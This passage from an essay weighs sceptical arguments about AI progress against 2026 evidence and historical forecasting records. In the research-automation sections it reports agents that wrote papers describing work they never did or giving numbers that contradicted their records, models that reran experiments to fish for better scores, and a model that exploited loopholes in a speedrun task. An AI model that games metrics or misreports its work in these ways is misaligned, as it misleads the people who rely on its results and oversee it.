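| Kapoor and colleagues: open-ended work | Models do poorly where success is hard to check | Automating AI research takes open-ended work | No date |
| Patel and Sutton: learning on the job | A model stops learning when its training ends | Most jobs take months of learning | Patel: even odds that machines match people at this by 2032; Sutton: no date |
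| LeCun: the physical world | Language models cannot predict what actions will do in the world | Planning and acting as people do requires such predictions | Something else will replace language models by about 2030 |
| Naam: reliability | Agents often fail at messy real tasks | Employers need whole jobs done reliably | Later than the best-known forecasts, but no date |

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, so they are not sceptics about AI in general. But Kapoor thinks fully automating open-ended research is a long way off, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news story.

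### Work that is hard to check

Training by reward is easiest where a program can check whether an answer is correct. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones, such as choosing a hypothesis or noticing that an approach has failed. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will soon do AI research by itself, and much of that research is open-ended.

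The main evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an agent the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to write its own paper on each. One question was about controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The original papers' writers reviewed the agent's papers as if for a leading conference, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

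The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. But its judgment was poor. In one run it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It dropped its most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and it finished both runs with more than half its budget for model use unused. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts made later, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

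Twelve of the coauthors made predictions beforehand, and their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, which looks reasonable. However, nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix, and that didn't happen. People who study these systems professionally had underestimated how well the agents would do the practical work.

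Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written what they were marking. Some researchers blamed the software around the model, but a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software failed in much the same way. The claim that the gap is growing is the weaker part of the argument, because one round of tests can show a gap but not whether it is widening. To find that out, Kapoor and colleagues will need to repeat the tests on newer models, as they plan to.

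A larger test supports the same conclusion. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes follow-up projects that scientists at American national laboratories suggested based on their own unpublished work, along with conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote fifteen papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, so such cheating may depend on the set-up.

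### Is checking really the dividing line?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI that fits the argument less well. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours on specialized chips and asked for a new method of further training a language model. A human team had recently published such a method, which the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would improve their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

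A program could score this task, so the models should have done well if checking were all that mattered. Even newer models that had apparently memorized the human method scored below it. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried the method and gave up after several bad results, much as the agents in the other study had abandoned their best ideas.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined records for seven optimization problems, such as compressing text and training a small language model quickly. It found no clear acceleration in progress on them, although the discovery of mathematical results and software vulnerabilities had sped up. The company Prime Intellect had AI agents compete at the training problem, and none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

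*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* is a partial exception. It reports that Claude Fable 5, when asked to train an image-recognition network to 94 per cent accuracy as fast as possible, both made real innovations and exploited loopholes.

The time and computing needed to check a result may matter more than whether it can be checked at all. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and definitively, whereas a training experiment takes hours of expensive computing and its result depends partly on chance. If this is right, models should improve at research as experiments become faster and less expensive, and the limit on what they can do is less fixed than the contrast between "verifiable" and "open-ended" suggests.

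### Can AI research speed up anyway?

AI research may speed up even if agents lack good judgment. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a model that did much of another model's post-training from a fairly vague request. In November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

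The sceptics have an answer to this. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that work gets done. If agents do half the work a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their usual pace, research as a whole is 1.98 times faster. We would therefore expect roughly a doubling if agents were superb at checkable work and useless at everything else. We would also expect a doubling if they made every part of research twice as fast, so the estimate can't settle the argument.

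A dated goal makes a better test. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it was making strong progress towards its goal of an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The argument would have failed if, by then, agents had answered the questions of at least ten unpublished papers and the original authors would accept half of the results. Asking for much more than half would be unfair, because Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers a leading conference accepted.

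### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of progress on checkable work. METR has skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has an even chance. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, and it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

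In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher concluded that, after only a month, forecasts made on 14 January for the whole year were already much too conservative.

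METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

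Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing the length of tasks that models could complete from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but models have since made the harder increase quickly.

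METR also tested models on work that needs judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models had improved on tasks that are hard to score, which is some evidence that this weakness is not permanent.

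### Learning on the job

Patel came to his argument by trying to use language models to help produce his podcast. In a June 2025 essay, he wrote that they did a passable job but could not get better at it the way a human assistant would. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of children who each play once and leave. The teacher gives the next child, who has never touched the instrument, notes on what went wrong, but no set of notes would be good enough.

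In an interview with Patel that September, Sutton went further, saying that language models imitate what people write and have no goals in the world, so they can't learn from events that they were wrong. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

Some evidence from 2026 supports the limit premise. Epoch AI built EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game, to see whether models improve at a hard task by attempting it. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concluded that they struggle to do so. METR's account of its time horizons is also consistent with the premise, because it compares the models with a new employee who lacks background knowledge, not with someone who has done the job for years.

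Written notes help AI systems learn from experience more than the saxophone analogy implies. Agents now keep files of what they have tried, and OpenAI's models did much better on the ARC games once they could keep their earlier reasoning. Companies also release new models every few months, so an assistant improves even if each model stays the same. It is also doubtful that workers in many jobs must learn on the job to be useful. A temporary bookkeeper who knows the trade can be useful on the first day, and a language model starts with knowledge of most trades.

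Patel's forecasts are unusually easy to score. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email, and even odds that by 2032 it could learn any office job as easily as a person. In December 2025 he predicted that in 2026 companies would release something they would call continual learning, but that matching people might take another five to ten years.

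Patel gave even odds, which are hard to refute with one outcome, so only a very early success would count heavily against him. For example, a company could keep an agent on one job for six months without changing the model. If the agent's errors fell as fast as a good new employee's, and this worked across a range of office jobs before the end of 2028, Patel would have been much too pessimistic.

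### The physical world

LeCun's claim that no amount of text would teach a model what happens to an object on a moving table failed within a year, but he has kept his main view. He often supports it with a comparison of data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of information from the eyes at about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

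That is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that text alone can't supply what a child learns by looking.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. Most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats the second before, whereas writers mostly avoid repeating what they have just said. Children who are blind from birth receive no visual data, yet they grow up with plenty of common sense. They do have touch and movement, which supports LeCun's wider case, but their example suggests that counting bytes is a poor way to measure what someone can learn.

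LeCun's alternative is a *world model*, a network that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to its own actions. His version predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores details such as the movement of individual leaves. In June 2025 his team at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which they had trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could pick up and put down unfamiliar objects in laboratories absent from its training data, with success rates of 65 to 80 per cent. LeCun has since left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion to develop such systems.

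These are good results for so little robot data, but they don't show that language models are a dead end. Physical Intelligence's robots, which have done longer jobs in unfamiliar kitchens, use models trained first on text and pictures and then on a great deal of robot data. LeCun could therefore call them a step towards world models, while his opponents could call them language models adapted to control robots.

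The date he set avoids this ambiguity. In January 2025, he said that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use language models of the current kind as the central part of an AI system. He will have been wrong if the leading systems of January 2030 still have such a model at their centre. At present it looks likely that they will, because all the leading general-purpose systems are still built this way with three years to go.

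### Whole jobs

Tests of AI on paid work can give very different results. In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken people about 29 hours on average. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. GDPval, which OpenAI had published a month earlier, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's nearly half the time.

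The tests differ mostly in how much of the job they include. GDPval gave the model everything it needed and usually asked for a single document or a few files. The freelance projects required finished products, and agents often handed in incomplete work or files that would not open. The agents in both tests are more than a year out of date, so the figures are better evidence of how much the choice of task matters than of what models can do now.

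OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' work are more recent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Sceptics describe this same unevenness, and here it appears within a single profession at a company that builds the agents.

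Naam asks how long a task can be if an agent is to succeed 80 per cent of the time. A projection from general test scores gives 26.7 hours for the best model of early September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real tasks, which therefore comes to

26.7 × 60 / 133 ≈ 12 minutes

The gap shrinks to 33-fold when Naam compares estimates for the same model. A gap that large is still strong evidence against reading METR's horizons as the length of job an employer can hand over to a model. METR has never recommended that reading, and it lists the neatness of its tasks among the reasons against it.

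This is weaker evidence that agents are bad colleagues, because nobody has measured people the same way. A new researcher given a vague half-day task will often come back with a question. Some of the tasks may also be impossible. OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth paying for, since the heaviest users among them run up bills of $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

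Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than forecasts imply. A reasonable test would be whether agents at OpenAI finish 80 per cent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help by the end of 2027. Reaching that level wouldn't be astonishing, since the completion rate nearly tripled in seven months. For work outside software, the equivalent test would be whether clients accept agents' work on most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

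### Are the models already general?

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, at the University of California, San Diego, think the sceptics are using the wrong standard. In a comment in Nature in February 2026, they argued that current language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard, including Turing's. They wrote that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, and that no human has either.

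They also answered several of the arguments above. On world models, they replied that a system has one if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances, and a language model can predict that a glass dropped on tiles will probably break and a pillow won't. They argued that intelligence doesn't require a body, since nobody thinks a person who cannot move is less intelligent. One can say the same about learning on the job. Someone who can form no new memories after a brain injury may still be highly intelligent, although few employers would hire them for a job that changes every week.

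Some sceptics reject the terms used in the debate. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers dispute what both "intelligence" and "generality" mean, so it is hard to say that a machine has achieved either. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender argues that the term AI lumps together unrelated technologies, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess or translate, and makes them look like a single technology that can do all these things. Her argument described the field well in 2016, but it is much less convincing when applied to a single language model that translates, writes software and proves theorems.

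Chen and colleagues are right that one model can now handle a very wide range of tasks. This doesn't weaken Patel and Naam's argument, because they are predicting which jobs a machine will be able to do and when. An agent that can attempt any of the 240 freelance projects is general, but freelancers will keep their jobs if clients reject most of its work.

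## Did those who predicted general machines forecast any better?

Many sceptics were wrong about chess, translation and office work. Until about 2010, though, the dates predicted by people who expected general machines were mostly less accurate than the sceptics'. Since about 2021, people who expected fast progress have usually been closer than the sceptics.

### Simon's four forecasts

Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a speech at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958) published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

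| What Simon expected by 1967 | When it happened |
| --- | --- |
| A computer is world chess champion | 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1996 on a generous reading, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra; 2026 on almost any reading |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Disputed; perhaps the 1990s, when an audience took a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing |
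| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | It never did |

Simon's evidence was a handful of programs. One found proofs in logic, one could tell the letter O from the letter A, and one designed small electric motors. He admitted that there were still very few such successes. The programs all dealt with small, tidy problems, and he assumed the same methods would soon work on large, untidy ones.

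Simon never conceded that he had been wrong. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. Three of the four were right about the direction of progress, but none came true within the ten years he had given them.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces it to the 1960 essay on managing corporations, though people usually date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book. The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 if we start from the book, and machines were far from capable of this in either year. Simon also wrote in the essay that he expected people to keep plenty of jobs, so his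 forecast was less extreme about employment than the quotation suggests.

Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field and led research on it at MIT, was about as optimistic. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. The word "may" means this forecast can't be scored as right or wrong, but machines had not surpassed us when Minsky died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote more boldly that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that forecast failed in the 1990s.

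Minsky probably didn't make the even worse forecast that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. He denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the article, which misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. In those 11 years, his central estimate moved 15 years later, though the two targets weren't quite the same.

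### Was the whole field so optimistic?

Muehlhauser looked up many of the old forecasts in their original context and concluded that excitement about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. After that, most researchers were more cautious. In 1977, John McCarthy said that building such machines would take five to 500 years. These findings only partly support the common argument that we should discount what artificial intelligence researchers promise now because they have always promised too much.

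Muehlhauser thinks the second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow job. The collection of forecasts he examined includes only three individual predictions of human-level machines made between 1971 and 1992.

Not everyone agreed with Simon and Minsky, even in the early years. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who later chaired the ALPAC committee, that Pierce's general picture of computers was "almost completely false". When Minsky offered bets on what an existing computer could eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

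The earliest survey, from 1972, found similar disagreement. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent after more than 50 years. The first group was clearly wrong. The last group was right if human-level intelligence includes physical skills such as plumbing, but only roughly right if it means office work, since ChatGPT came out in 2022, 50 years after the survey.

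AI researchers were badly overoptimistic for about fifteen years and then mostly stopped giving dates. That record is a weaker reason to discount current forecasts than seventy years of failed promises would be.

### Twenty years away

The best-known evidence against all such forecasts is a collection of 257 predictions about artificial intelligence made between 1950 and 2012, assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level machines. Expertise apparently made no difference, as Armstrong and colleagues report a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, excluding predictions beyond 2100.

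Over a third of the predictions put human-level machines 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts and non-experts both did this, as did people whose predicted dates had already passed. Such a date is close enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check soon.

The spread in these figures comes from forecasts made over six decades, so part of it may reflect when people wrote rather than how much they disagreed. A related collection of 65 individual forecasts is also a poor sample of expert opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of them came from three groups: the first researchers in the field, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

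Forecasters who always say "about twenty years" will also be right eventually. That forecast was badly wrong in 1960 and 1985. In 2010 it meant human-level machines in 2030, which now looks reasonable for work on a screen. The pattern shows that these forecasters knew little about the date, but not that human-level machines would always stay twenty years away.

### Kurzweil's scorecard

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on machines that recognize print and speech, made many more predictions that could be checked. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers judged them in random order, allowing until 2011 for each to come true. Of their 531 judgments, 27 per cent were "true", 15 per cent "weakly true", 14 per cent "weakly false" and 32 per cent "false". The volunteers could not classify the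 other 11 per cent.

That makes 42 per cent true or weakly true. Reviews that Kurzweil himself commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 (94 per cent) and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent).

Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 per cent was impressive because many of the predictions were specific. They may be right, but nobody knows what a well-informed engineer would have scored on the same list. They also concluded that Kurzweil's method of extending exponential trends in computing deserved more trust than his personal judgment, since he seemed to learn so little from his mistakes. The gap between the scores, like Brooks's treatment of driverless taxis, is a good reason not to let forecasters score their own predictions.

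### When the forecasts became too slow

Since 2016, large surveys have asked researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. The estimate moved thirteen years earlier between the last two surveys, which were about fourteen months apart and between which ChatGPT was released.

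The answers depend heavily on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was almost seventy years later, at 2116, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. People who named a year for a given probability put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Any single date from these surveys is therefore weak evidence of what researchers believe.

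Their forecasts for particular tasks were sometimes too late and sometimes too early. In 2016, researchers expected machines to write a good high-school essay by 2026 and to beat the best students at the Putnam mathematics competition around 2050. Language models could write the essays by 2023, and in 2025 they outscored the best human competitor on Putnam problems. But the researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022, and none could. Grace and colleagues found that later respondents gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey. Writing and mathematics came before laundry, as Simon had expected.

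Forecasts of test scores are easier to check. The table includes one from 2021, when professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of school competition problems. The 2022 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the forecasts for 2025 come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
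| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021: best score on MATH by mid-2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2022: gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probability of 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 |
| For 2025: very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| For 2025: repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| For 2025: simple computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
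| For 2025: computer security contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| For 2025: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| For 2025: Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events, mostly political ones. In the 2022 tournament, they gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes that occurred on four AI questions, while experts gave 24.6 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so the superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

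Across all 38 questions settled so far, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. They also did not beat a rule that assumed no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The result therefore only modestly supports trusting trend lines about AI.

The forecasters for 2025 predicted test scores much more accurately. They were predicting only a year ahead, and half of them expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030, so they were not inclined to dismiss fast progress. They still underestimated revenue by almost half.

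Experts have kept raising their expectations and still fall behind. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked about METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, rather than 50 per cent. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The same experts' median date for a machine that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, if it comes this century, was 2050.

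Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace the most, and experts underestimated it too. Those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies, and not by much. What they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

Their boldest statements have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached verdicts on five famous predictions by September and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Another miss was the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that machines would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Software did become good at reading scans, but radiologists also do other work. The site deliberately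 picks the most prominent predictions, so its success rate of one in five is a poor measure of optimists in general.

### Effort and insight

Armstrong and colleagues suggested in 2014 why some dates are much easier to predict than others. Some goals need only *grind*, their term for applying enough work and money to a problem that people know how to attack. Their best example is the steady growth in computing power, where thousands of engineers each make small improvements and the total is fairly predictable even though no single improvement is. Other goals need *insight*, a new idea that nobody can schedule.

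This helps to explain the errors on both sides. Simon and Minsky thought that general machines mostly needed more of the same work, but it took decades to develop the missing ideas and computers powerful enough to use them. Gary Marcus made the opposite mistake by underestimating how far effort would take researchers in deep learning. It also helps to explain why one-year forecasts of test scores can be quite good, since companies now increase computing power and data fairly steadily.

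The paper's example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, and its point was that nobody could predict when someone would find one. If building a general machine was that kind of problem, forecasts of the date should have had very wide margins of error.

Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day.

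As Armstrong and colleagues had implied, forecasters did not see the date coming. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is a yearly chance of

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06

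or about 6 per cent, and AI helped to solve two in 2026. The experts also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of them gave 81 per cent and another quarter only 30 per cent.

The proof also weakens the distinction between effort and insight. Part of the insight came from a model, and companies improve models largely by spending more on computing power and data. If that continues, effort will produce some of the ideas that used to depend on luck and talent, and it may become easier to predict when they will come. But Alpöge chose where to search, which is a reason for doubt.

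## Why is it hard to put a probability on these arguments?

Forecasts of when AI would solve major mathematical problems have been wrong in both directions. In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI's agents did so in September 2026. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that was too early, in which Aidan McLau thought it 60 per cent likely that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. That forecast is a failure if scored only as right or wrong, but it was about nine months out, while the researchers' median was out by nearly three decades.

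Most of the sceptics gave no probability. Some of the reasons come from their wording and could have been avoided, but others come from the subject and would make it hard for even a careful forecaster to give one.

### No date and no threshold

Nobody can give a probability to Bar-Hillel's 1960 claim about translation because the "foreseeable future" it refers to has no fixed end date. The claim was right if that period ended in 1990 and wrong if it ended in 2025.

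Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable testable prediction inside a vague argument, but sometimes there is very little to test. In one of their examples, Bruce Edmonds built on mathematical results to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. A program could still beat every human being in every situation that people will ever meet, so the proof rules out almost nothing that anyone cares about in a general machine.

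Anyone who rewrites someone else's argument can also distort it to suit their own views. Armstrong and colleagues warn against broadening a claim one dislikes until it is easy to refute, or narrowing a claim one favours until it is hard to refute.

### Today's methods and all methods

Levy and Murnane wrote that a left turn across traffic was very hard to program "at present", and others soon shortened this to "cannot". A reader in 2005 could reasonably have been 99 per cent sure of the original claim. A reader who was equally sure of the shortened one was making a forecast with no end date from evidence about the software of 2004.

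Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, noticed the same mistake among researchers. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), he describes popular articles in which the heads of AI laboratories explained why general machines were decades away. They said that they didn't know how to build one with their present tools, that their present results took enormous effort, and that the systems they worked with every day were stupid. All of this was true, but only of the tools they had then. He asked people on Twitter how old a neural network result has to be before one computer science graduate can reproduce it in a week. The most common answer was five years.

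That was an informal poll of people whose credentials he didn't know, though he thought the answer was about right. The point is also weaker than it looks, because better tools make old results easier to get but don't guarantee new ones. The tools for self-driving cars improved enormously in the 2010s, but driverless taxis still took ten years.

The timing of better tools depends partly on luck. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a forecasting model by asking whether it would still have worked if history had gone slightly differently. Researchers used graphics chips developed for video games to train the neural networks that transformed computer vision in 2012. If fewer people had bought games, chatbots might have arrived years later, and many sceptical forecasts would have held up for longer, even though the reasoning behind them was no better.

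### Guessing what a task requires

Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence. People know roughly what they need to play chess, but he could infer little from that about what a machine would need.

Armstrong and colleagues explain that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth project made the opposite mistake. Computers were already doing complicated calculations that only very able people could do, so the organizers saw no reason to think that understanding English would be much harder. One of them had designed the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits (about 9 kilobytes) of memory. Anyone who expected a machine like that to think was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary, and in 1955 it was not obvious whether that assumption was right.

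A forecaster can limit the damage by treating the two routes to automation separately:

P(task done by t) = g·u + (1 − g)·n

Here *g* is the chance that general machines exist by time *t*, *u* is the chance that they can do the task if they exist, and *n* is the chance that a narrow system does it if they don't. Take some invented numbers. General machines are very unlikely by the date, so g = 0.05. They could certainly do the task, so u = 1. And a narrow system has a fair chance of doing it without them, so n = 0.4:

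0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43

A sceptic who shows only that general machines are very unlikely will probably put the chance near 5 per cent, but the right answer on these numbers is 43 per cent. The sceptic has checked the timing premise but only assumed the need premise.

For chess in 1979, a forecaster had little to gain from arguing about when general intelligence would arrive, and more to gain from studying *n*. Doubling *g* to 0.1 raises the answer only from 0.43 to 0.46, while raising *n* from 0.4 to 0.6 raises it to 0.62.

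For office work in 2026, by contrast, *g* is close to 1, because models can already attempt almost any task on a screen. The result of the formula therefore depends almost entirely on *u*, the chance that they can do a particular job well enough, which is what Patel and Naam are arguing about.

The formula leaves out the case where general machines arrive and can't do the task but a narrow system can. Including it would raise the answer a little whenever *u* is below 1.

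### Standards that move after a success

AI researchers have long complained about the *AI effect*, in which people stop calling something intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Before 1997, some people thought a computer chess champion would be a sign that general intelligence was on the way. Afterwards, hardly anyone did.

Yudkowsky offers a more charitable explanation than the usual one, which is that critics are moving the goalposts. Nobody knows beforehand how much intelligence each task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Deep Blue's victory was some evidence that machines were getting better and stronger evidence that chess was easier than people had thought. He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, because its makers had applied fairly general methods to Go.

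A critic who revises the standard for generality after a machine meets it may be honest. But critics can do this after every success, and a forecaster who always does will never be proved wrong.

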